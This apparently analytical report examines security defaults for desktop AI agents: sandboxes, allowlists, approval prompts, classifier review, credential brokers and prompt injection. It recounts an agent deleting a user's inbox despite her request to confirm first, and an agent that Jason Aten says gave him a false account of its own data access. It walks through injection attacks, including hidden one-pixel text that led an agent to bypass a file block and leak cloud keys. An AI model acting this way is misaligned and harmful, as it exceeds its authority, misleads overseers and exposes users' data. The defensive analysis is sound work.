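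An owner can also isolate only some sessions. OpenClaw's "non-main" mode leaves the owner's main conversation outside the sandbox and puts every other session inside. Since each incoming email gets its own session, commands prompted by a stranger's email would run in the sandbox, while the owner's requests would work as before. This would be a good default for anyone who connects a mailbox. It would not isolate direct messages from other approved people, which go into the main session unless the owner separates them. The accountant's request for the March invoices would also fail until the owner shared that folder, though sharing one folder read-only takes little work.

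The strongest objection to such a default is that it would require Docker, which would stop many people during installation. On Linux, operating-system rules avoid that problem. On other systems, the vendor could turn on the mode only where a container program is present. Where there isn't one, the vendor could ask owners whether to continue without it when they connect the mailbox.

### Why the command allowlist kept failing

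An owner who doesn't want a sandbox can restrict OpenClaw to an allowlist of commands. Suwansathit and colleagues assign 77 advisories to the part of the program that enforces this restriction. Most of these flaws probably affected only owners who had tried to be careful by turning the restriction on, since OpenClaw never checks the list by default.

The root cause is that OpenClaw identified commands by parsing their text. This is unreliable because a shell is a programming language. It rewrites a line before running it, and the programs it starts may start others or interpret their options flexibly. OpenClaw would have to predict all of this correctly to decide from the text alone whether a command is on the allowlist.

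Between February 22 and 24, 2026, the maintainers fixed three such flaws, which had arrived as separate bug reports. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that all three broke the same assumption. They recommend that the allowlist interpret a command as the shell would and refuse anything it cannot fully interpret. Refusing unclear commands is sound advice, but interpreting commands as the shell would requires a second version of the shell's rules inside the allowlist. Programmers would have to keep the two versions identical on every system where OpenClaw runs, which is hard to do for long.

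A vendor can avoid much of the problem by not using a shell. The model would name one program and list its arguments, and the agent's code would start that program directly, so there would be no command line for a shell to reinterpret. Agents could no longer combine several programs in one line, as they constantly do now, and many tasks would take more steps.

Even an allowlist that identifies every program correctly permits whatever those programs can do. An agent allowed to run Python can do nearly anything, because the model can write its own programs in that language. OpenClaw lets owners restrict an entry to particular arguments, such as one specific script, but an unrestricted entry for the same program overrides that limit. A separate setting, off by default, requires approval for code written directly into a command, even if the program that runs it is on the list. An owner who relies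 on the allowlist should turn this setting on.

When a program in a sandbox tries to open a file, the kernel checks that file against the sandbox's rules, however the command was spelled. An allowlist can still help inside a sandbox by catching mistakes and reducing the number of prompts, but a vendor should not offer it as the only barrier against a hostile command.

### How people answer approval prompts

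An approval prompt avoids the parsing problem by leaving the decision to a person. This works if that person reads and understands each command. The best data on how people respond to these prompts come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result because it is promoting a replacement for them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier article gave 93 percent. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, which is more telling. People apparently do object when they see a whole plan in ordinary language, although they may reject many plans because the approach is poor rather than dangerous.

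Anthropic also ran a controlled study, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, but it explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Many testers probably never read the prompts closely or could not tell what the commands would do. Showing fewer prompts would do more to help testers read closely than to help them understand the commands.

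The study may exaggerate how careless people are with their own machines. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose, whereas a programmer whose own database is at risk might check more carefully. But consumer agents are for people who have less technical knowledge than professional testers and would find a shell command harder to judge.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any code written in a language such as Python, which is close to permitting everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. An approval setting that looks strict at installation can therefore protect far fewer people a few months later.

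### Making prompts harder to misuse

Vendors can narrow what an approval covers. In OpenClaw, choosing "Always allow here" now permits only that exact command in the same folder. Approvals saved before version 2026.8.1 did not depend on the folder, so the update deactivated them, and owners have to approve those commands again. TechSpot reports that one-time approvals also expire if an automation changes its behaviour. But narrow approvals produce more prompts, and frequent prompts led Claude Code's users to write broad rules.

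The command that runs must also be the one the user saw. If another process changes a script after the user approves it but before it starts, the user hasn't approved the code that runs. When a user approves a command, OpenClaw records the command, the folder and the program, along with the script file if it can identify one. It blocks the command if any of these has changed. This check isn't meant to cover every way a program can load further code.

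An agent that can control the mouse could click the approval button itself. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a prompt is waiting. This protection does not cover other automation software on the same computer, and the project advises against combining prompts with unrestricted computer control when the owner does not trust the model. Sending the prompt to the owner's phone would be safer, as long as the agent cannot operate the phone too.

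### Letting a model approve commands

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most prompts on its individual and team plans with auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. OpenClaw has a similar optional mode, and Codex has one called Auto-review.

Anthropic says its version lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without review. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass re-examines only those. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain hidden instructions. If the classifier blocks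 an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

This design accounts for how rare dangerous commands are. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block about 40 harmless calls for every dangerous one it caught. If each block produced a prompt, almost all the prompts would again be for harmless commands, and the user would soon learn to approve them. Sending the refusal back to the agent avoids most of these prompts.

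How many dangerous actions the classifier misses depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- |
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers, reviewed by the testers | 86.4% |
| The same commands, reviewed by auto mode | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
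| 128 ambiguous requests in a stress test | 81% |

In the study with the testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 commands, 800 of which people had approved. People blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total to 943. An inattentive human reviewer therefore adds almost no protection against clearly dangerous commands.

The 52 real cases came from the work of Anthropic's employees, so they are closer to ordinary use, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. A careful person who gave that instruction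 would know what it was meant to cover, so Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful review of important systems.

The 81 percent figure deserves less weight than the others because it comes from a second-hand account of the stress test, Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests about running and maintaining software systems, so any reviewer would struggle to tell what the user had authorised. Part of the problem was that many risky changes were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them later through version control, which records every change to a project. That reasoning fails if an edited file takes effect before anyone looks at it.

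Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve commands themselves, as Anthropic advises for important systems.

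In a commissioned test, Trajectory Labs tried attacks that hide instructions in content the agent reads. In 720 attempts against each of three Claude models, no attack succeeded in auto mode. Without any reviewer, the average success rate was 0.09 percent, or two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so there were few for the classifier to block. The effect of a reviewer is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so the second figure may be out of date.

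Auto mode is very probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise approve every prompt without reading it or turn prompts off. But it relies on a model to predict what a command will do and what the user wants, and the model can be wrong about either. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the announcement of the original preview, recommended using it in isolated environments. The new default turns on the classifier, but users must still enable the sandbox themselves.

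### One harmful upload under three arrangements

Suppose a bookkeeper asks her agent to add up a folder of invoices. One invoice contains a hidden instruction, and the model follows it by requesting a shell command that packs the whole folder into one file and uploads it to a stranger's server.

OpenClaw has no limits by default, so the command runs under her account. The upload takes a few seconds, and the agent then reports the correct total, so she has no reason to look further.

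With prompts only, the agent's code holds the command and shows it to her. If she is away from her desk, OpenClaw refuses the command by default when the prompt times out. If she is there, she sees a long command containing a web address, perhaps after approving a dozen similar commands that only read the invoices. About one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a command they should have refused. If she approves the command, the upload proceeds as it would have without the prompt. She may not see a prompt at all if she has already given broad standing approval to the program the command uses.

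In a sandbox without network access, the command can read the invoices, because she has shared that folder for the task, and can pack them into a file. But the upload fails, even if someone has approved the command, because the container has no outside connection. The model receives an error message and can still finish the sum, which doesn't need the internet.

The model might then try to send the file another way. OpenClaw's gateway, including the part that delivers chat messages, runs outside the sandbox. If the agent may attach files to messages, it could send the invoices that way, so the vendor has to limit such tools separately. The vendor also has to limit OpenClaw's "elevated" setting, which lets chosen commands run outside the sandbox. If she has shared the folder with write permission, a harmful command could delete the invoices even though it could not upload them.

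With the internet blocked, the agent can't do tasks she gives it that need a connection, such as looking up the day's exchange rate. With a list of permitted destinations, she could allow the bank's site and keep everything else blocked.

### Summer Yue's inbox and the need to stop an agent

Summer Yue's request that her agent confirm before acting was only text in the model's context. If she had turned on OpenClaw's command approvals, they could have held back the deletions from her inbox, provided the agent was deleting mail through shell commands. If it was using a dedicated mail tool, those approvals would not have applied, and the tool would have needed its own rule. Users are unlikely to know which method their agent uses. Vendors would do better to base approval on an action's effect, so that deleting mail requires consent whichever tool does it.

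If an agent asks before deleting each of 2,000 messages, the user will approve the deletions carelessly. A person can answer sensibly if the agent asks once, giving the total and a few examples. Moving the messages to the trash first, and emptying it only after some days, would give the user time to reverse a wrong answer.

Yue also could not use her phone to stop the agent. An agent that accepts commands from a phone should also accept a stop command from that phone, and ordinary code, not the model, should carry out the stop.

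OpenClaw checks for certain stop phrases before a message reaches the model. Release notes from the month of the incident list new ones, including "stop run", "please stop" and versions in other languages, and add tolerance for capitals and exclamation marks (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase has to be the whole message. This prevents a question about a bus stop from interrupting a task, but someone whose emails are being deleted is likely to type "stop deleting my emails", which does not appear to match. An unnecessary pause does little harm and a missed order can do a great deal, so the software could pause on any short message from the owner that contains "stop", and then ask whether to continue. A stop button in the phone app would let the owner halt the agent without relying on the software to interpret a message.

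When the user stops the agent, the software should block the model's next reply, end running commands and their child processes, and cancel queued commands. OpenClaw rightly invalidates an approval pending on a connected device when the user cancels the request, so tapping "allow" later cannot restart the command. Scheduled tasks should also stay paused until the owner resumes them, or the agent may start the same job again an hour later. An automatic time limit on runs is no substitute for a stop control, since OpenClaw's default limit is 48 hours and an agent can empty a mailbox in minutes.

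## Protecting passwords, tokens and operating-system permissions

Shutting down an agent does not invalidate its passwords and tokens, so anyone who has copied one can keep using the account it opens. A vendor can reduce this risk by restricting which credentials the agent collects, where it stores them and how much each one allows.

### What an agent holds after setup

A new agent needs access to its model, usually through an API key or a sign-in with the provider. A thief who gets the key can run up charges on the owner's account.

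Each mailbox, calendar or chat service adds its own tokens. Under OAuth, a service often issues an access token that expires after about an hour and a refresh token that the agent can exchange for new access tokens, sometimes for months. A stolen refresh token is therefore more valuable to an attacker than a stolen access token.

An agent that controls the owner's browser can use every site where the owner is signed in. The browser stays signed in by sending a cookie, a piece of data that the site accepts in place of the password. A service can limit an OAuth token to reading mail, but a cookie normally gives the agent nearly all of the owner's rights on the site.

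macOS also asks the owner before an app may use the microphone, the camera or certain folders. The broadest permission, Full Disk Access, lets an app read data belonging to other apps, such as the Messages database. A permission belongs to one app, so a thief can't copy it, but another program on the same Mac may be able to use it through that app. Cisco Talos' *How multiple vulnerabilities in Microsoft apps for macOS pave the way to stealing permissions* describes eight flaws that could let an attacker load malicious code into one of Microsoft's apps and gain whatever permissions the user had granted it.

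### One token from storage to use

Suppose a translator connects her mailbox to an agent. The mail service asks for her consent and issues a token, which the agent stores. When she asks for today's messages, the model outputs a tool call that names the mail tool and the date. The tool's code fetches the token from storage and sends it with a request over an encrypted connection. The mail service checks the token and returns the messages, which go into the model's context.

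The model never needs the token in its context, but a shell command that reads the file holding the token can put it there through its output. The token then goes to the model provider, probably into a saved transcript, and possibly to a stranger who planted a hidden instruction to send it.

| Where the token is | Whom this stops | Whom this does not stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain file that only the owner's account can read | Someone with another account on the computer | Any program running under the owner's account, or anyone with an unencrypted backup |
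| Encrypted store | Someone who gets the file without the key | A program that can also read the key |
| Operating system's keychain | On a Mac, most other programs, even under the owner's account | Malware that has the owner's password, or anyone who can steer the app that saved the token |
| Separate broker | A misled model, or a command it runs, that tries to reveal the token | Anyone who breaks into the broker or misuses the actions it allows |

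Encrypting stored secrets gives limited protection, because an agent that starts unattended needs the key without anyone typing a passphrase, and the key often ends up on the same disk as the secrets. The macOS keychain protects them better because the system checks which app is requesting a secret. The equivalents on Windows and many Linux desktops generally release a secret to any program running under the same account.

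Even the Mac's keychain does not protect its contents from all malware. SafeDep's *From YouTube Ad to Root* analyses malware that arrived through a fake installer for the charting program TradingView. The malware saved the user's administrator password, ran with full control of the system and collected keychain items, browser databases and keystrokes.

A broker is a separate program that holds the token and adds it to requests on the agent's behalf. The model never receives the token, so a stranger's instruction cannot make the model reveal it. Muse has a broker in Meta's cloud. According to Columbus, each user's virtual machine keeps credentials for connected services outside the area where the agent runs, and a process called Sentinel inserts the real token as a request leaves.

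A misled agent could still ask the broker to forward all the translator's mail, so the broker has to check actions as well as hide tokens. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Sentinel, which allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval.

The boundary around the broker matters just as much. Researchers at NebuSec broke through Muse's boundary, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. Muse used the Chromium browser to turn web pages into documents, and a malicious page could run code in the agent's area during the conversion. A weakness in how Sentinel handled outgoing requests then let the researchers extract conversations and stored memories. To reach the credentials, they also needed flaws in the Linux kernel, which they used to escape the agent's container and take control of the user's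 virtual machine.

Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited them. The researchers did not show a way into other users' machines. The broker didn't stop them, but it forced them to find an additional, harder break.

An outside researcher also reported a flaw that could have exposed a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. According to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*, Meta initially gave the flaw the third-highest rating on a five-point scale and was adding a clearer warning to the product. This may be one of NebuSec's findings or a separate flaw.

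If an agent runs entirely on the owner's computer, its vendor can also build a broker, but the broker should run under a different operating-system account from the agent. If the two share an account, a shell command from the agent may be able to read the broker's files.

### How the Muse app gave away its own token

On September 21, 2026, the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app, which Meta had released four days earlier, and published code that demonstrates the attack. His foundation's blog, Objective-See, lists no fuller technical account, so the public details come from that code and press reports.

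The attack worked only if the attacker first ran a program under the owner's account on the Mac and the owner then dictated a request to Muse. How much the attacker gained depended on what the owner had allowed Muse to do.

Muse sent dictation to Meta's servers for transcription. An undocumented setting in the app's preferences held the server address, and any program running under the owner's account could change it without special permission. If an attacker changed the address to point to their own program, Muse sent that program the recording and the token for the owner's Muse account.

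The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant Into a Backdoor* (2026) reports that the attacker could then read the dictated request, add instructions that Muse would follow, and use the token to read old chats and control the agent directly. Wardle also used the token beyond the Mac, making Muse on his own iPhone report its exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send. *В ИИ-помощнике Meta Muse обнаружили серьезную уязвимость* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Хакер, adds that he could make Muse write malicious files to the disk and take pictures with the camera. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them by itself.

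The attack worked without breaking the keychain or Meta's cloud because the app itself sent out the account token, attached to a request for transcription. That token was in effect a master key, since a thief who controls the Muse account can tell Muse to use the mailbox without having the mailbox's token. Sentinel's protection of tokens was therefore a weaker barrier than it appears.

OpenClaw's control panel had a similar flaw, which sent its gateway token to an address taken from a link. A vendor can avoid this by writing the permitted addresses into the app's signed code, where another program cannot change them without being detected. Giving the dictation feature a token valid only for transcription would also help. A thief could then have transcribed speech at Meta's expense, but not located anyone's phone.

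Wardle suggested transcribing speech on the Mac with Apple's built-in software, which would have removed this route. Meta may have preferred its own transcription for accuracy or for languages that Apple handles less well, but neither reason requires sending the account token to an address that other programs can edit.

Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting from the public version, and Wardle confirmed the fix on September 22. Removing the setting closed the route but does not by itself cancel a token that somebody has already stolen.

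Wardle published without telling Meta first. He said that users needed to understand the risk and that public disclosure is often the fastest way to get such a flaw fixed. Meta's quick response is consistent with this, although it might have moved just as fast after a private warning. Publishing first also made working code available before owners had the update.

### Whether malware on the machine is the vendor's problem

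David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs correctly called the flaw a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit. Meta also said the practical risk was low because the attacker needed malicious code already running on the victim's device. Wardle replied that an attacker could get malicious code running with ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to paste a command into their own computer. Apple added protections against ClickFix in macOS 26.4, which should make the trick harder to use on an up-to-date Mac.

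Software vendors often exclude malware already on the machine from the threats they defend against, and they have a reasonable argument. Malware running under the owner's account can read many of the owner's files and change the programs the owner can change. A vendor could spend months protecting its app from such malware and still fail to stop it.

The argument is weaker on a Mac, because macOS limits what one app can take from another. Malware without permission to use the microphone or camera normally cannot use them, even when it runs under the owner's account. By taking over Muse, it could get access that macOS had denied it. Such an attack is called "privilege escalation" because the attacker gains rights it did not have before.

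Operating-system vendors already take responsibility for flaws like this. Microsoft's *New macOS vulnerability HM Surf could lead to unauthorized data access* (2024) describes a bypass of the permission system that Apple fixed, even though exploiting it also required an attacker to be on the machine. Microsoft then began working with browser makers to better protect local configuration files, which are similar to the file that held the Muse setting.

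A sensible test is whether the agent gives malware something it did not already have. Muse did, because the stolen token gave access to the owner's phone and could have kept working after the owner removed the malware from the Mac. Wardle also warned that security software might miss the activity because it came from a legitimate, signed app.

Malware that copies an agent's files is a less clear case, because it could read any other plain file on the disk just as easily. But the agent may have gathered credentials for a dozen services in one predictable place. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day*, makes the related point that ordinary data-stealing malware has to find browser data, passwords and documents separately, whereas a compromised agent may offer all of them through one interface that is already signed in. A vendor can't keep malware off the computer, but it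 can avoid concentrating so much access in the agent.

Malware could also start a coding agent the owner has installed and tell it to search the disk for passwords. The agent would have no more access than the malware itself, but it could recognise a password in a badly named document that a simple script would miss, and the owner would pay for the search. An approval prompt helps little if the malware can turn prompts off when it starts the agent. A vendor could require a fingerprint or the account password before the agent runs without prompts. That would interrupt people who run agents from scripts, so they would need a way to authorise each script in advance.

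### The disputed claim that Muse read private messages

The second Muse controversy was about whether the agent had exceeded its permissions with no attacker involved. On September 19, two days after the Mac app's release, Muse sent *Inc.* magazine columnist Jason Aten an article idea that drew on a private conversation in Apple's Messages app. Aten says he had never given Muse permission to read his messages.

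When Aten asked Muse where the idea came from, the agent said it had seen notifications on his screen. Aten did not think notification previews could explain so much detail. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, he then found evidence that Muse was synchronising the Messages database on his Mac and had reached row 187,462.

Meta denied that Muse had read Aten's messages without his consent. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a user must first grant Full Disk Access in macOS and turn on the Messages connector in Muse, and the company said even a software bug could not get around the system's permissions. Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* reports that Singleton admitted the agent was wrong when it said it had seen only notifications. Aten maintains that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear in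 the list of apps that could have it.

*Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes an independent test that supports Meta on the technical point. Reece added code to his own Mac app, which like Muse runs outside Apple's app sandbox, to try to read the Messages database. macOS blocked the attempt because the app lacked Full Disk Access. He also tried to work through Terminal, which might have that permission, but macOS showed a prompt that Aten would have noticed.

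Reece's test shows that the obvious routes are closed, but Meta's claim that no bug could open one is too strong. Apple had to fix the HM Surf vulnerability in 2024, and in September 2025 Objective-See described a flaw, still present in macOS 26, that let malicious search plug-ins leak data from protected files. There is no evidence that Muse used such a flaw, and Meta would have had little reason to.

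The row number also does not establish that Muse copied the 187,461 rows before it. It marks a position in the database, and a program that reads only new messages might record the latest row as its starting point. But a program would normally need some access to the database to learn the number, so the number still needs explaining.

Aten may have granted the permission earlier and forgotten, the app may have displayed its settings wrongly, he may have misread the synchronisation record, or there may have been a real bug. Given Reece's test, a forgotten permission seems most likely, though it conflicts with Aten's account of the list. Determining the cause would require a forensic examination of his Mac or reproducing the behaviour.

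Either way, Aten could not find out from the agent what it had read. A model can give a plausible explanation without any record of what the surrounding software did. The app should use its own logs to show which permissions are active, when the owner granted each one and which data the app has read with it, all on one page.

### OpenClaw 2.0 and the credentials already on the machine

Setup in OpenClaw 2.0 begins by looking for models the owner can already use. According to Help Net Security, it checks for API keys, existing sign-ins to Codex, ChatGPT or Claude's command-line program, and suitable models in Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on the owner's computer. It then sends a test request to the chosen model and, if that works, saves the choice and its credential.

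This is convenient and has some security benefits. The owner does not have to copy a key from a web page and paste it into a file or a chat, where it might remain for years. A local model needs no key from an outside provider.

But an agent that reads mail is now billed to a sign-in that someone created to edit code. If she later suspects the agent, she has a reason to put off revoking the sign-in, because her coding tool would stop working too. The provider may also be unable to tell from its records which program made a request. On a work laptop, the sign-in may belong to her employer.

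OpenClaw's setup searches for existing credentials, but it seems to involve a choice rather than reusing them silently. A good version would list each credential it finds and the program that created it, then wait for the owner's agreement before sending the test request. The first option should be a new key with its own spending limit. Setup also needs to store the credential at least as safely as before, because copying a token from a keychain into a plain file would remove the keychain's protection.

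Version 2.0 also leaves some data unencrypted. To start faster, it keeps a limited snapshot of the transcript in the browser's profile, the folder where a browser stores its data. The snapshot can contain secrets, since the owner may have pasted a password into the chat or a command may have printed an API key. Browser data is also among the first things that data-stealing malware collects.

OpenClaw could encrypt the snapshot with a key in the keychain, or remove anything that looks like a token from it before saving. Either would be worth a short delay at startup. OpenClaw's incognito mode keeps a conversation out of the normal transcript on disk, but it is off by default, and the model provider still receives every message.

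### Safer defaults for credentials

An agent should start with read-only access. A read-only mail token would have stopped Summer Yue's agent from deleting her inbox, whichever tool it used. The agent can request permission to write when the owner first asks it to send a reply, which adds one more consent screen. If a service does not offer read-only tokens, a broker can refuse requests that would change anything. Muse lets users separate reading from writing and restrict a permission to a particular task or service, according to Axios.

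The same approach works for operating-system permissions. An app can ask for the microphone when the owner first taps the dictation button, and for one folder instead of the whole disk. If it requests everything during installation, the owner can't judge which permissions the agent will need.

Tokens should also expire quickly. If a thief finds a week-old backup, a one-hour token in it is useless, but a 90-day token may have up to 83 days left. Expiry doesn't help if the backup also contains the refresh token, so the vendor should protect the refresh token more strongly. The best protection is to tie it to a cryptographic key that cannot leave the device, which makes a copy useless elsewhere. Malware on the device could still use the token there.

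A separate account for the agent limits the damage further. The translator could give her agent its own mailbox and forward only job enquiries to it, so a thief who took the token would not see her bank statements. Her clients would get replies from an unfamiliar address, though, which many freelancers would dislike. Sharing a calendar with the agent's account is easier, since most calendar services let people share calendars read-only.

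Separate accounts also let a service distinguish the agent from its owner, which some agent vendors won't want. Хакер reports that Amazon began blocking purchases through Muse, calling it an unauthorised agent. A vendor that fears such blocks has an incentive to let its agent pass as the user, but then neither the owner nor the service can restrict the agent without also restricting the user.

By default, an agent should store passwords and tokens in the system's keychain if the keychain checks which app is requesting them. Otherwise, the agent should use a broker that runs under its own account. If a small server has neither, setup should tell the owner that the tokens are stored in a plain file and suggest using tokens with fewer permissions.

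The agent needs a page that lists every credential it holds, with the date of last use and a button to revoke each one. The button has to cancel the token at the service that issued it, because deleting only the agent's copy would leave any stolen copy working.

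## Limiting the harm from instructions hidden in what the agent reads

With prompt injection, an attacker can get the agent to use a token for them without having to steal it. No developer has found a way to rule out prompt injection, so vendors have to assume that some hidden instructions will succeed and choose defaults accordingly.

### Why a model can't reliably tell whose instructions it reads

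The model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. Markers in the sequence show where the user's message ends and a tool's output begins, and developers train models to give the user's message more weight. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a web page, but it doesn't enforce that behavior as a rule in ordinary code would. The model calculates each new token from the whole sequence, so any part of it can influence what the agent does.

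The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases with the same problem. A website that pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command may run part of that text as a command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent, because a model has to interpret a text to use it.

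Attackers can also forge the markers. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that put imitation markers and pieces of chat formatting into outside content, so the model may treat the attacker's text as part of the conversation. Software can remove exact copies of the markers, but a model may also respond to rough imitations.

Even perfect labels would not fully solve the problem, because users often want the agent to follow instructions that somebody else wrote. A programmer who says "set this up using the guide on that page" wants the agent to follow the page's instructions. The agent then has to judge which of those instructions belong to the task, which is hard because a well-written injection looks like another step in the guide.

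In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed an OpenClaw agent retrieving a web page with an instruction embedded in it, dropping the user's task and printing a phrase they had chosen. The demonstration establishes that the attack can work, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

### One attack from hidden text to stolen keys

In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a complete theft using Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. According to Willison, a web page offered a guide to connecting a program to a business service, but it also contained instructions in type one pixel high, which a human reader would almost certainly miss.

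The hidden text described a tool for drawing a picture of the user's project. The instructions for using it were to gather some code and the user's cloud-service keys, put them into a web address and open that address. The agent added these steps to its plan, presumably because they looked like part of the work.

Antigravity's file viewer blocked the agent from opening the file that held the keys because the project excluded that file from version control. The agent read the file with a shell command instead, then used its browser to open the address, which contained the keys. By default, the browser could visit only the sites on a list, but the list included a service that lets anyone create an address and read whatever is sent to it. Opening the address therefore sent the keys to the attacker.

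The agent had permission to use all of these tools. Google had two sensible defaults, but both had gaps. The file restriction covered only one of the tools that could read files, and the list of sites included one where a stranger could collect data. Google's known-issues page already listed this kind of data theft as something the company was working to fix. A newer model might well refuse the hidden request, but the gaps would remain for any request it did not refuse.

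### Which abilities should not be combined

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find private data and send it to the attacker. If the agent lacks any one of them, this kind of theft fails, no matter how readily the model follows injected instructions.

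Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It recommends that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things within a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Because Meta's version counts changes as well as communication, it also covers harm other than data theft, such as an agent deleting files on a stranger's orders.

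Many useful desktop agents need all three. Suppose a wedding photographer lets an agent handle her business mailbox. She finds clients through emails from strangers, the mailbox holds contracts and home addresses, and the agent sends replies. Meta gives three ways to make a similar email assistant comply, which would affect her as follows.

| Ability removed | Setting | What the photographer loses | Remaining weakness |
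| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading untrusted text | The agent reads mail only from senders she trusts | Help with enquiries from new clients | A trusted sender may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account |
| Reaching private data | The agent works in a mailbox that holds only new enquiries | Answers that depend on her calendar or contracts | A hijacked agent can still send messages in her name |
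| Sending freely | The agent writes to trusted recipients, or she approves each draft | Immediate replies to new clients | She may approve a draft without reading it |

The last row is probably the best default for her because the agent can still read everything and prepare the work. Willison also thinks that, of the three capabilities, the ability to send data out is the easiest to remove without making an agent much less useful.

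Meta also allows an agent to change its abilities during a session if the change breaks an attack path. The agent might start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A hidden instruction from the web could still distort the agent's work on the private data but could not make it send the data anywhere.

### From the rules to default settings

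The first default that follows from these rules is to browse while signed out. The agent should open web pages in a browser profile with no saved logins, so that a malicious page can't direct it into the owner's bank or webmail account. Meta suggests this for a research assistant, along with a restrictive sandbox. If a task requires a login, the owner can sign in to that one site for that task only. A signed-out session still has private data if it can open the owner's documents, so a session for general browsing should also start without access to them.

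A second default is to block outgoing messages once the agent has read untrusted text. The software would set a flag when such text enters the context and keep it set until the session ends. The model couldn't change the flag, so an email that misled the model couldn't lift the restriction.

The hard part is finding every route by which data can leave. Willison's collection of reported leaks includes several that a vendor could easily overlook. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such an email can make the mail program contact an outside server to load an image. Anthropic's Claude Cowork restricted connections to a short list of sites, but the list included Anthropic's own service for developers, and researchers had the agent upload files there to an account they controlled.

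Claude's chat service had a stricter rule, which let the model open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. This prevented an attacker from having the model compose an address containing private data, but the model could still reveal data through its choice of links. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and got the agent to spell out the user's name by following them. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. The block therefore has to cover any request in which the model affects the address or contents, or even just chooses the destination, including searches and image requests.

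OpenAI offers something close to this default in ChatGPT. Its Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that injections can still affect the accuracy of an answer. The mode is optional and removes some functions, so OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at elevated risk. Willison praises the mode but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. His inference seems fair, though the ordinary settings may still stop most attempts. A restriction that took effect only after the agent had read untrusted text would inconvenience users less than a permanent one and might be acceptable as a default.

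Every new enquiry would still trigger the lock on the photographer's agent, so the agent needs an exception for when she confirms the recipient. The confirmation should show the address and attachments exactly as they appear in the tool call, because a misled model might describe them wrongly. However, Meta warns that users may confirm without looking.

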